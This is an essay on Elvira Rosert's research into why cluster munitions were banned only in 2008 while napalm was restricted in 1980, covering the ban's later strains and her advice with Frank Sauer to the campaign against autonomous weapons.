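# Elvira Rosert on why cluster munitions were banned so late, and the lessons for autonomous weapons

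## 1945 to 1980: why the first attempt to restrict cluster munitions failed

A cluster munition is a container that opens and scatters many small explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Some types are dropped from aircraft and others are fired from guns, rockets or mortars. The CBU-24, an American bomb of the Vietnam War, held 640 to 670 bomblets with 300 steel balls in each casing, or up to 200,000 balls per bomb, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the campaign against these weapons. Nobody can aim the individual bomblets, and some fail to explode. After German aircraft scattered about 1,000 bomblets over the English port of Grimsby in June 1943, 47 of the 61 deaths came after the raid.

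Both features are hard to reconcile with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid unnecessary suffering. Such law rests on norms, which are shared standards of what states ought or ought not to do, whether or not a treaty records them. A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation or state that works to establish a new norm. The most important treaty here is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which a UN conference adopted in 1980. It combines a general framework with separate protocols on particular weapons, and its members customarily decide by consensus.

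Elvira Rosert, a German scholar of international relations, studies why states outlaw some weapons but not others that are equally cruel. Her doctoral research covered the prohibitions of cluster munitions, incendiary weapons and landmines, according to IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where she became a junior professor in 2017.

American forces used cluster bombs and napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks and burns, on a massive scale in Vietnam. In *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, Rosert (2018) compares the injuries they cause. Napalm burns through the skin into muscle and nerve, while cluster munitions drive tiny pieces of shrapnel deep into the body, and survivors of either may need treatment for life. Both weapons were candidates for restriction when the CCW negotiations opened in 1978, and delegates had heard both described as inhumane for years. Yet the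 finished treaty contained a protocol on incendiary weapons, including napalm, and none on cluster munitions, which states did not ban until 2008.

Rosert chose to compare napalm and cluster munitions because they are so alike, which lets her set aside some familiar explanations. One is that states only give up weapons they no longer want, but American forces had just used both heavily, and opponents of a napalm rule came to the talks with studies of how well incendiaries worked. Another is that some forums are more likely to produce new rules than others, but the same forums dealt with both weapons. The argument about military value is weaker than the one about forums, because heavy use shows that armies valued both weapons but not that they valued them equally. American designers had worked on fragmentation weapons since the Korean War as an answer to massed infantry, and a government might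 well give up some uses of napalm more readily than those weapons.

### Attention as a cause

Rosert's own answer is salience, the amount of attention an issue receives on an agenda. An agenda is the set of issues that an audience or institution attends to at a given time, ranked by importance. Earlier research on norms had mostly treated attention as a product of campaigns. Rosert accepts that campaigns produce attention, but studies how existing attention helps or hinders them.

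In Rosert's model, media attention begins with journalists, who choose stories for their news value. Sudden, rare or intense events are newsworthy, especially if further events keep new information coming. So are stories with a human face, a risk close to home or a controversy. An issue that passes this filter must still cross a threshold of attention. After that, coverage attracts more coverage, in what Rosert calls a cascade, until audiences tire or a fresher issue takes its place. An issue that has once been prominent is easier to revive years later because people recognise it.

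Attention then affects four conditions that other scholars already considered important for a new norm. The first is adoption by gatekeepers, established organisations such as the Red Cross or Human Rights Watch whose choice of issues determines which ones others take up. Gatekeepers learn of prominent problems more easily and think regulation is more likely, so they are readier to spend money and staff on them. The second is mobilisation of the public, activist networks or friendly states, which is easier when people already know the issue. So is the third, social pressure, which means shaming governments that use a weapon and praising those that renounce it. The fourth is framing, which means presenting an issue so that certain features and certain moral or legal principles stand out. Rosert's point is that even the best framing has no effect on people who never see it.

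In a second article, *Norm emergence as agenda diffusion* (2019), Rosert uses the wider idea of agenda diffusion, her term for the spread of an issue from one agenda to another on its way to becoming a norm, for example from newspapers to a gatekeeper and then to a conference of states. Rosert's *Publications* gives the article's subtitle as "Failure and Success in the Regulation of Cluster Munitions". *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020) draws on the article for two points: humanitarian advocates tied unexploded munitions to the recovery of societies after war, and talks outside the CCW offered a more favourable setting. Levinson's *Idea Entrepreneurs*, a study of UN talks on cybersecurity, cites Rosert's 2019 work for the need to examine the stage before a norm exists. The measurements below come only from the *Salience* article.

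### Napalm and cluster munitions in the news

Rosert collected every New York Times and Guardian article from January 1945 to October 1980 that contained "napalm" or one of four terms for cluster munitions. She added meeting records from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the UN General Assembly and the CCW negotiations, and coded passages for their statements about each weapon.

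In the two newspapers, napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions overall, and more in every year except 1945 and 1978. Demonstrations, public statements and other acts of mobilisation concerned napalm 14 times as often, and statements shaming someone for making, selling or using the weapon were 8 times as frequent for napalm. In General Assembly debates, napalm led by 20.6 to 1.

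Napalm began to attract more public attention than cluster munitions during the Korean War. Newspapers printed daily UN communiqués that mentioned napalm among the weapons in use. Coverage was fairly high for twelve months before the first acts of social pressure and for almost two years before any mobilisation. Then, in March 1952, The Guardian described in detail a person struck by napalm. Letters to the editor followed, and churches and civic groups condemned the weapon. Rosert thinks the report caused such outrage because people had been reading the word every day without knowing what it meant. American forces also used cluster bombs in Korea, as Borrie notes, but these gained no comparable attention, so use alone did not make a weapon an issue.

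The outburst faded with the war, but napalm returned to the news as a political issue in the early 1960s, when critics objected to its use by Portugal in Angola and by France in Tunisia. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked American policy in Vietnam, including the use of napalm, in a letter to The New York Times. Protest grew quickly from 1965. People picketed Dow Chemical for making napalm, and some protesters used napalm to burn draft files. Attention had begun to decline by 1972, when the photograph of children fleeing a napalm attack at Trang Bang renewed it.

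Attention to cluster munitions never crossed the threshold. Coverage peaked briefly in 1967 and reached its highest level in 1978, over Israel's use of US-supplied cluster munitions against civilian targets in Lebanon. No further events sustained that coverage. Even for cluster munitions, though, there was some attention for about two years before mobilisation and social pressure began. The two newspapers' reports on anti-war demonstrations never mentioned the weapon, though a few articles covered protests against Honeywell, which made it.

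Napalm received 7.3 times as much attention as cluster munitions and 14 times as much mobilisation, so it drew about twice as much protest for the attention it received. Rosert finds this puzzling and looks for an explanation in how the two weapons were framed. Much of the vocabulary overlapped. The press linked both weapons with death, injury and children, and diplomats called both indiscriminate and a cause of unnecessary suffering. But people who discussed napalm explained how it hurt its victims, by fire and burns, while those who discussed cluster munitions rarely described any specific injury. Speakers and writers linked cluster munitions with fear only twice in the whole body of material.

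### From Lucerne to the 1980 treaty

Gatekeepers can take up neglected issues, and the ICRC, a leading one, eventually did so with cluster munitions. Its draft rules of 1956, written after the Korean War, proposed to prohibit only two kinds of conventional weapon, incendiaries and delayed-action weapons. After the Vietnam War drew at least some attention to cluster munitions, the ICRC asked government experts to examine them alongside napalm, and later put both before a committee of states. UN Secretaries-General followed media attention more closely. U Thant's report of 1970 called for limits on napalm and weapons of mass destruction, and the next report, in 1972, dealt only with incendiaries. Kurt Waldheim's report of 1976 covered more weapons but named only incendiaries in its title. The ICRC's support makes it harder to blame the failure to restrict cluster munitions on neglect by the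 organisations that usually matter.

At a diplomatic conference on humanitarian law in Geneva in early 1974, Sweden also led Egypt, Mexico, Norway, Sudan, Switzerland and Yugoslavia in proposing bans on both weapons. Their text, which Borrie reprints, would have outlawed cluster warheads whose bomblets eject "a great number of small calibred fragments or pellets". The sponsors objected to the wide area the fragments covered and the many wounds each victim suffered. Unexploded bomblets played comparatively little part in the diplomacy, although Earl Martin, an American who had worked with refugees in Indochina, had warned in The Washington Post in July 1973 that Vietnamese farmers would be finding them for generations.

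The ICRC convened government experts at Lucerne that autumn. The United States, which had stayed away from an earlier round, took part and joined several European states in attacking the Swedish-led proposals. One participant saw two camps, with one describing the weapons' effects and asking for limits while the other disputed those descriptions. Delegates at Lucerne gave napalm 5.8 times as much attention as cluster munitions. By Rosert's count, the sponsors' efforts reduced the ratio to 2.6 in the following session, the closest the two weapons came to equal attention in these talks.

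The sponsors' commitment to the cluster munitions ban faded when the experts met again at Lugano in early 1976. Eric Prokosch, a historian of anti-personnel weapons who attended both meetings, thought the Swedes had lost interest in it. Delegates had turned to proposals with better prospects. Mexico and Switzerland wanted to ban weapons that injure with fragments X-rays can't detect; France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed rules on recording minefields and on mines laid from a distance; and a third proposal sought to protect civilian areas from incendiary weapons. Attention to napalm rose by more than half while attention to cluster munitions slipped, and the ratio between the two widened to 4.4.

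After that, the outcome was largely settled. At the preparatory conference for the CCW, a larger group of like-minded states, now without Norway, still asked for a ban on incendiary weapons but no longer for one on cluster munitions. Only Mexico submitted a draft clause on cluster munitions. The conference set up no working group and held no informal plenary on the subject. No draft protocol reached the main negotiations, where delegates were busy with the texts already under discussion.

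The superpowers were the last obstacle to a protocol on napalm. The United States resisted it, and the Soviet Union would agree only if the United States did. Press coverage had almost stopped by then, and Rosert found only two articles on the CCW conference, both reporting its end. Delegates nevertheless kept referring to public revulsion at napalm and to the General Assembly's demands, and felt that they could not go home without a result. The United States gave way, and the Soviet Union followed. The Guardian reported in October 1980 that the like-minded group had shamed the Americans, and perhaps the Soviets, into a concession.

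Protocol III places modest limits on incendiary weapons but does not ban them. It forbids incendiary attacks on civilians and on military targets within concentrations of civilians, and protects forests unless they conceal military objectives. Rosert acknowledges that lawyers have called the protocol weak, and bases her argument on the social norm against napalm, which she considers strong despite breaches. That distinction is fair, but it means that the "success" in her comparison partly reflected public revulsion from the start, which was probably linked to the attention napalm received.

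### How far the inference holds

We cannot test whether better press coverage in the 1970s would have led to restrictions on cluster munitions. Rosert acknowledges that attention and mobilisation can each cause the other, but her main reply is that attention came first and mobilisation and pressure followed. Her best evidence comes from the Korean War, where nearly two years of matter-of-fact war reporting preceded the protests, so campaigners cannot have produced that attention.

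The evidence from Vietnam is less clear, because reports of protests and similar events made up almost half of napalm's coverage over the whole war, and outnumbered reports of its use from 1967 to 1970. The ratio of 7.3 therefore includes much of the mobilisation it is supposed to help explain. Lugano is even harder for the model to explain. Attention to cluster munitions in the conference room fell because Sweden and its partners, facing resistance from other governments, stopped pressing for restrictions. At that decisive step, the loss of attention looks more like an effect than a cause. Rosert could answer that the sponsors would have held out longer with an angry public behind them, as they did over napalm. The pressure that delegates reported makes this plausible, but it remains a conjecture.

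Prokosch, in a foreword to Borrie's book, offers a simpler explanation. He suggests that napalm drew larger protests because anyone can imagine being burned, while the design of a cluster bomb has to be explained. Rosert finds the same contrast in her material and regards framing and attention as complementary causes. She argues that stigmatising words for cluster munitions existed but hardly anyone saw them, and that more attention to the weapon would have made them more visible. This partly answers the objection. In her model the features of an issue help to create attention, so dread of fire can make a weapon more newsworthy and therefore more salient. But the more of the gap between the two weapons fire explains, the less is left for accidents of timing and coverage to explain, and those accidents are what make attention interesting as a separate cause. The Guardian's 1952 report also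 fits both explanations, since readers already knew the word "napalm" but were moved only when they read a description of burns.

Two newspapers are a limited source. Rosert added The Guardian to offset the American outlook of The New York Times, and the UN records include speakers from the rest of the world. Her search terms for cluster munitions were "cluster bomb", "cluster munition", "cluster weapon" and "fragmentation bomb". Borrie reports that people at the time also used "anti-personnel bombs" and "pellet bombs", so the search may have missed articles that used only those names. Including them could shrink the ratio, though it seems unlikely to erase a sevenfold lead. Protest against cluster bombs may also have been larger than the two newspapers suggest. Borrie quotes an account that describes the CBU-24 as a symbol of the war, like the child burned by napalm.

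Governments also contributed to the low attention cluster munitions received. In 1974 Michael Krepon, whom Borrie also quotes, concluded that Pentagon officers had presented cluster bombs as standard ordnance so that they would not become a political issue as napalm had. If Krepon was right, the weapon's main user was partly responsible for the low attention. Rosert's model, which includes journalists, issue features and attention cycles, does not treat this as a separate cause. Rosert's doctoral thesis, summarised in PRIF's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, adds that the norm against incendiary weapons may have made cluster munitions seem acceptable or drawn attention away from them.

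Two cases are too few to settle this, and the other two protocols of 1980 show that attention should not be treated as a general explanation. States banned undetectable fragments in a single sentence. Borrie points out that the ban did not cover the American weapon that had prompted the concern, and states gave up little by agreeing to it. The mine rules grew out of a proposal by three Western military powers, so outsiders had less need to press reluctant governments to address the subject.

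Rosert similarly does not consider attention sufficient for a new norm, or important in every case. She expects her findings to apply where norm entrepreneurs outside government start the process, where governments are likely to resist, and where the issue is mainly ethical and not very technical, so that it can stir public opinion. The last condition may be the hardest to meet for autonomous weapons, whose technology Rosert and Sauer describe as abstract and complex.

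## 1980 to 2008: how cluster munitions came to be banned, and how the ban has held

A second chance to ban cluster munitions was missed in the 1990s. Rosert writes in a project description among Universität Hamburg's *Forschungsprojekte* that there was talk early that decade of a joint campaign against cluster munitions and landmines. The campaign that followed concentrated on anti-personnel mines and won a treaty banning them in 1997. In *Die Nicht-Entstehung internationaler Normen* ("The non-emergence of international norms"), the book based on her doctoral thesis, Rosert (2019) argues that both times, an emerging norm against another weapon hindered one against cluster munitions.

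### Permissive effects

Rosert calls this kind of obstacle a permissive effect. She takes the idea from Nina Tannenwald, a political scientist known for her work on the taboo against nuclear weapons. For instance, a strong taboo on nuclear bombs can make heavy conventional bombing look restrained.

Rosert distinguishes three dimensions in her project description. In the attentional dimension, concern about one problem leads people to overlook others. In the constitutive dimension, stigmatizing one practice makes others acceptable. In the regulative dimension, giving up one practice makes it possible to carry out another. PRIF's shorter summary of the thesis refers to two mechanisms, presumably lost attention and greater acceptability, with the change in conduct as their result. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons shows how this could work. A commander whose government had accepted it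 could no longer order an air attack with napalm on a military target inside a town, but no comparable rule prohibited such an attack with cluster bombs.

To test the idea, Rosert worked out what the documents should contain if each mechanism had been at work, then looked for it in several thousand newspaper articles and verbatim negotiating records. These dated from 1 January 1945 to 31 May 2008, the day after states adopted the ban. Her method combines content analysis with process tracing, which means following a case step by step to check for evidence of each link in a proposed causal chain. The title of her chapter on the whole period, *Erfolg nach zweimaligem Scheitern* (2019), or "success after failing twice", summarizes the history.

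The loss of attention is the easiest part to believe. Human Rights Watch, one of the field's gatekeepers, knew about the weapon by 1994, when it urged the United States not to sell cluster bombs to Turkey. Yet efforts to ban cluster munitions stalled while the landmine movement grew, according to Corsi's *Towards peace through legal innovation* (2009). Still, campaigners who pick one weapon because they think they can win will leave much the same documents as campaigners who have simply stopped paying attention to the others. The regulative dimension needs still more evidence, because it requires showing that armies used cluster munitions in place of weapons they had given up. American, British and French forces used them in the 1991 Gulf War, six years before the landmine treaty, so the treaty did not cause that use, at least.

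Rosert (2024) later fitted the idea into a general typology in *Effects of international norms*, in which prohibitions can have unintended permissive effects and obligations to act can have unintended "omissive" ones.

### From Kosovo to Lebanon

After the landmine treaty, NATO used cluster munitions in Kosovo and the United States used them in Afghanistan. Corsi credits these conflicts with reviving the movement for a ban. In December 2001 the ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the British group Landmine Action used a CCW meeting to call for a moratorium and new rules. The two gatekeepers, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, thus took up the issue early and brought it to a conference of states almost at once.

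Cluster munitions came onto the CCW's agenda as part of a broader topic, explosive remnants of war, meaning the unexploded and abandoned munitions that fighting leaves behind. Rosert and Sauer note that advocates linked these remnants to post-war recovery, and cluster munitions fitted that theme well. Handicap International, in *Faktenblatt Streubomben 2026* (2026), puts the share of bomblets that fail to explode at up to 40 percent, and higher in individual cases. Landmine Action reported that bomblets in Lebanon blocked water supplies, delayed repairs to power lines and kept people from clearing rubble.

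This complaint differed from the one Sweden and its partners had made in 1974, which was about fragments and wounds. It also fitted the way the law was developing. Rosert observes on the Universität Hamburg page that recent treaties, including those on landmines and cluster munitions, rest on the rule against indiscriminate weapons and mainly protect civilians, while napalm remains legal against soldiers. The complaint was not new, however. A 1983 UN report on the "problem of remnants of war" had already included an appeal to regulate cluster munitions, with no visible result. This is consistent with Rosert's point about frames that few people see.

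The CCW's members set up a group of experts, but the United States, Russia, Israel, Pakistan, India and China opposed specific rules on cluster munitions. In November 2003 the members agreed on a protocol about clearing up remnants after a war, but it did not restrict any weapon. By Rosert's logic, the protocol could have had a third permissive effect, because governments could now cite it as their answer to the problem. It did not have that effect, perhaps because campaigners had by then organised against cluster munitions specifically. Civil society groups founded the Cluster Munition Coalition that month, after American and British forces had also used cluster munitions in Iraq.

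National governments took up the issue between 2004 and 2006. Belgium passed a law against the weapon, and Norway paid for independent research that Borrie considers important to the change in the international debate. During the war in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, Israel is thought to have fired more than two million submunitions, and 60 percent of the strikes fell near residential areas, according to Landmine Action research reproduced in Tufts University's *Faculty & Staff Media*. This was the kind of sudden, intense event that counts as newsworthy in Rosert's salience model. Unlike in 1978, when Lebanon was also in the news, a coalition and several sympathetic governments were ready to make use of it.

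### Norway leaves the CCW

At the CCW's review conference in November 2006, Sweden and 24 other states proposed a declaration calling for a ban, but other participants blocked it. Within days Norway announced its own talks, to "take advantage of the political will now evident in many countries", and invited UN agencies, the ICRC and humanitarian groups to take part. At the first conference, in Oslo in February 2007, the participating states promised a binding treaty by the end of 2008. Further conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and people from affected countries spoke at a meeting in Belgrade.

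Rosert and Sauer, again drawing on Rosert's 2019 work, name two advantages of this setting: delegates could learn about the problem at regional conferences, and states could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. All 107 participating states adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008 without needing the vote. The option still mattered, because a government that disliked the draft could no longer stop it by refusing to agree and had to bargain for changes. Unanimity was also easier to reach because the United States and other firm opponents had stayed away.

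In the doctoral thesis *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, Borrie (2012) describes how the Oslo Process prompted reluctant states to allow negotiations in the CCW after all, with weaker aims. Those talks collapsed in late 2011, when more than 50 states, most of them members of the new convention, rejected a draft that they thought would undermine the convention.

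### What the convention bans

The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since August 2010, bans its members from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring the weapon, and commits them to clear contaminated land and help survivors. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition "designed to disperse or release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms" (quoted in Verfassungsblog's *Cluster Munition and International Law*, 2023).

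That definition was the hardest thing to agree on. The Oslo declaration of 2007 had promised to ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians", which a government could read as allowing types that caused acceptable harm. Negotiators defined the whole category, banned it, and made anyone who wanted an exception argue for it, an approach Borrie calls "define-and-ban". Listing the bad types instead would have left campaigners to prove the case against each one. The older rules of humanitarian law had required critics to show that a weapon did too much harm for its military value, but now the weapon's defenders had to show that a particular model avoided both the wide scatter and the duds. They were badly prepared, since the governments that used cluster munitions had rarely made a sustained case that the weapons were useful.

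Only a narrow exception survived. A munition escapes the ban only if it holds fewer than ten submunitions and each one weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic devices that destroy or deactivate it if it fails. Critics of the treaty got more on military cooperation, where the final text lets members conduct joint operations with allies that have not joined. Borrie thinks American diplomatic cables published by Wikileaks support the suspicion that Washington had created this issue to slow its allies down.

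### Other explanations

Borrie and Rosert agree on much of this sequence but give different weight to its parts. Borrie, whose thesis draws on nearly 90 interviews, argues that the decisive change was in officials' beliefs. Many had assumed that cluster munitions were reliable and militarily useful and did no exceptional damage to civilians. Campaigners and researchers gathered evidence that undermined those beliefs, and governments with different views could converge on the phrase "unacceptable harm". Much of this is compatible with Rosert's account. If napalm and landmines had made cluster munitions look like ordinary ordnance by comparison, the reframing Borrie describes explains how they eventually stopped looking that way.

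Rosert and Borrie set out to explain different things. Rosert asks why the issue arrived so late, and agenda diffusion explains that well, but it explains less about what states do with an issue once they have taken it up. Borrie finds that participants in the Oslo Process agreed on what counted as unacceptable harm only late in the process, when the subject had been at the top of their agenda for a year. Even with the issue high on the agenda, states could have agreed on a much weaker treaty, as they did for napalm in 1980. Borrie therefore explains the content of the ban better. Borrie's account may be biased, because Borrie attended many of the meetings and Norway funded the earlier history, but Borrie also stresses that the final negotiations showed the limits of what campaigners could achieve.

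In *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, Petrova (2019) compares the landmine and cluster munitions treaties and argues that states joined early because they wanted to be seen as leaders, and that campaigners encouraged them with praise more than they shamed those that held back. More surprisingly, Petrova thinks a norm can gain support because great powers oppose it. This is plausible because when the United States, Russia and China reject a cause, a country like Norway can lead it.

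The speed of the process supports Petrova's argument. In an influential theory, Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argue that a norm spreads quickly only after about a third of all states have accepted it, or 64 states in 2006. Sweden's declaration had 25 backers in November of that year, and 107 states adopted the Dublin text eighteen months later. Adopting a text commits a government to less than ratifying it, but support clearly began to spread quickly well below the theory's threshold. Rosert, who has a separate project on such tipping points, notes that nobody had tested the idea systematically.

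Praise fits easily into Rosert's model, which already counts it as a form of social pressure. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova 2018) argues that campaigners moved questions about the use of force out of closed military and diplomatic circles into public debate, and this fits the model easily too. The claim that great-power opposition helped the ban is harder to reconcile with the earlier failure. The United States also fought the Swedish proposals in the 1970s, and the sponsors gave up, so opposition alone can't have made the difference in 2007. It probably helped only because Norway had found a forum where opponents had no veto, and because the landmine treaty had shown ten years earlier that such a forum could work.

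### The ban since 2023

The ban's hardest test so far began on 7 July 2023, when the United States announced that it would send Ukraine artillery shells containing cluster munitions, the first of several deliveries. Neither country had joined the convention, and neither had Russia, which was already using cluster munitions in the war. Chatham House's *Supplying Ukraine with cluster bombs sends the wrong message to the world* (2023) reports that Ukraine promised to keep the shells away from populated areas, record where it fired them and clear up afterwards, but warns of the transfer's effect on countries that had yet to join. American officials gave a failure rate of 2.35 percent, while other estimates reached 14 percent or more.

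Rosert and Sauer discussed the decision five days later in Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Black and White* (2023). Rosert thought the transfer was clearly legal, because treaties bind only those who join them, but that it violated a social norm that reaches further than the treaty. She thought this norm explained why people were arguing about a lawful act, and she saw evidence of its strength in President Biden calling the decision "difficult". Sauer called the situation a dilemma with no way out. He expected others to accuse the United States of double standards, but he found it very hard to argue with a country fighting for survival and directed his indignation at Russia.

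When asked whether the deliveries would damage the norm, Rosert gave what she called an educated guess, perhaps coloured by wishful thinking. She said norms survive arguments about how to apply them much better than arguments about whether they are valid, and she saw no relevant government questioning the reasons for the ban. She thought treating cluster bombs as a last resort might even reinforce the stigma.

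Will Wright, a researcher at Bochum, disagreed in Völkerrechtsblog's *Dissecting the Debate on Cluster Munitions* (2023). He suspects that campaigners wrote the norm into law too early, when large conventional wars seemed to be over, and he argued that states that refuse to sign a ban surely do not think they are doing something they ought not to do. That argument goes too far, because a government can recognise an expectation that it rejects. But Biden's hesitation is weaker evidence than Rosert suggests. Sauer himself mentions the concerns of American partners, many of which have joined the ban, so Biden may have been deferring to their rule without accepting it. American law also restricts exports of cluster munitions with a failure rate above one percent, which suggests a narrower norm against unreliable cluster munitions.

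Events since then have gone against Rosert's guess. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first member to leave the convention, citing the threat from Russia. Nobody has shown that the American deliveries influenced that choice, but a government that withdraws because it wants the weapon is questioning more than how the rule applies. Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) reports new threats of procurement and proliferation, and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports an increase in civilian casualties.

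Members have not left in large numbers, though. Human Rights Watch counted 124 member countries in September 2026. That figure probably includes states that have signed but not ratified, since Wright gave 111 ratifications in July 2023, and a net gain of 13 in three years, with one member leaving, would be remarkable. Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, notes that the convention's members met in Laos in the autumn of 2026. They now have a new five-year action plan, which goes further than earlier plans on climate and the environment, according to CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026).

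## 2017 to 2021: Rosert and Sauer's advice to the campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. A few already exist, such as the Israeli Harpy, whose only use is to wait over an area and attack radar stations without human supervision.

Ten non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, according to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017). Several came from the landmine campaign, as did leaders such as Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch and Jody Williams. The campaign launched publicly on 22 April 2013. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) notes that campaigners cited the landmine treaty in support of their demands. The CCW's members began informal talks in May 2014. In 2017 the subject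 moved to a formal group of government experts, which could discuss and report but not negotiate a treaty.

By May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries, and 30 states supported a ban. Rosert and Sauer count all 30 as CCW members, but Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, counts 26.

Frank Sauer, a researcher at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which co-founded the campaign. He had already called for a ban in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016). He and Rosert wanted binding law as much as the campaigners did, but thought the campaigners were pursuing it in the wrong way.

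### The comparison with lasers and landmines

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare autonomous weapons with blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines, which diplomats often mention as parallels. They divide a campaign's strategy into three parts: how it frames the issue, which actors it wins over, and which institution it uses to make the rule.

Armies in about thirty countries took an interest in lasers, which can measure distances, guide munitions and destroy a tank's optical sensors, but can also destroy eyes. Diplomats discussed them in the 1970s as "future weapons", which made them seem much less urgent than napalm. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986. The ICRC joined them in 1989 and held four expert meetings, preferring to persuade governments quietly rather than shame them. It helped that everyone can imagine going blind. The United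 States went from opposing a ban to being a leading supporter, and the CCW adopted one in October 1995, before blinding lasers had become ordinary equipment. The ban covers only weapons designed to blind permanently, because the United States insisted on that limit.

Landmines were already in use worldwide, and soldiers considered them indispensable. Campaigners published figures from field hospitals and photographs of people who had lost limbs, and cited studies that disputed the mines' military value. When the CCW agreed only on weak limits, Canada led negotiations outside the UN. Only governments that supported a ban had full voting rights, and two-thirds of them could adopt a text. These governments finished in 14 months, without China, India or Russia.

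| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Permanent blindness, a cruel injury to soldiers | Lost limbs, mainly presented as harm to civilians | No typical injury and no clear category |
| Actors | Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC, later Human Rights Watch; little public campaigning | More than 1,000 organisations, with Canada in the lead | 160 organisations and 30 states, with no state in the lead |
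| Institution | CCW, by consensus | Talks outside the UN, with a two-thirds vote available | CCW, by consensus |
| Result | Ban in 1995 | Ban in 1997 | Talks, but no treaty negotiations |

Rosert and Sauer use cluster munitions only as a supporting case, so their advice on autonomous weapons draws less on Rosert's main case than one might expect. They mention the framing of war remnants, the change of forum, and campaigners' description of cluster munitions as "de facto landmines".

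### Why the old strategy fits badly

Rosert and Sauer have few complaints about how the campaign recruits allies and educates diplomats. Their criticism concerns the framing and the institution.

A ban on autonomous weapons is harder to define than a ban on landmines, because autonomy is not a distinct object but a function that almost any weapons system will soon be able to have. A crew may switch it on for one task and off for another, and from outside the weapon may look just like a remotely controlled one. Autonomous weapons are also hard to stigmatise. They can fire all sorts of munitions, so they leave no characteristic wound, and in 2020 campaigners had no photographs of victims.

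The phrase "killer robots" attracts journalists, who like to illustrate it with a picture of the Terminator. But it also makes the weapons sound like science fiction, which lets opponents of a ban dismiss the talks as premature. Lasers had also seemed like science fiction in the 1970s.

The campaign's main legal argument was that machines cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer agreed that the machines of the time could not, but didn't want the campaign to rely on a flaw that engineers might fix.

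Horowitz and Macdonald had made some of these points three years earlier. They also stressed military value, which they thought might matter most. By the 1990s newer technology could do most of what mines did, so the major powers could give them up. Autonomous weapons would react faster and could keep fighting when radio links fail. Rosert and Sauer list such advantages but don't treat military value as a separate factor in their comparison. This is a weakness, since even a well-framed campaign may fail against a weapon that powerful armies believe they need. Sauer gave the point much more weight in 2021. He described blinding lasers as an exotic capability that states could give up with little loss, and landmines and cluster munitions as at least partly replaceable, but he thought armed forces saw autonomy as a potential game-changer.

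Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their study cannot rank the parts of a strategy or show which combinations are sufficient. Studying two successful bans adds to the difficulty, because a failed campaign might have had many of the same features. Cluster munitions would have been a harder test, since two earlier attempts to restrict them had failed.

### Arguing from human dignity

The first recommendation is to put human dignity ahead of the danger to civilians. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that if the objection to these weapons is that they hit civilians, a machine that hits only soldiers becomes acceptable. They reject that conclusion because soldiers have dignity too. They also fear that it would lead to restrictions rather than a ban, with autonomous weapons allowed at sea or in marked "kill boxes" where few civilians are likely to be. In the terms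 of Rosert's work on cluster munitions, this would be a permissive effect, because a norm against indiscriminate machines would make precise ones acceptable.

Rosert and Sauer themselves argue that a machine doesn't understand what it means to take a life, and so reduces the person it kills to a data point. They believe killing in war should at least weigh on somebody's conscience. They think this matters to the person who dies and even more to the society responsible, which would no longer have to concern itself with killing if machines did it.

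Others had already made the argument from human dignity. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings, and reports that some CCW members had taken it up. Rosert and Sauer complain that the argument kept being overlooked. In August 2018, the CCW's expert group listed ten possible guiding principles, of which five were legal and none mentioned dignity.

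Critics object that nobody agrees on what dignity means, a difficulty that Rosert and Sauer associate with *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Rosert and Sauer reply that the laws of war already depend on vague terms such as "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering". This answers the charge of vagueness well, but it doesn't show that a machine's decision to kill someone violates dignity when a soldier's decision to kill the same person would not.

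Sauer's legal example does not show this either. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the law treated the passengers merely as a means of saving others. The ruling shows that dignity can have legal force. But humans would have given the order to shoot, so the ruling did not depend on whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

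In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several ways, but argues that other weapons can too. A landmine, for instance, kills whoever steps on it, and nobody decides on that person's death. Sharkey supports a ban and advises campaigners to combine several kinds of argument. She disagrees with Rosert and Sauer less than it seems, because they also want to use every valid argument and are mostly concerned with which comes first. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, similarly finds the theoretical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to require a prohibition.

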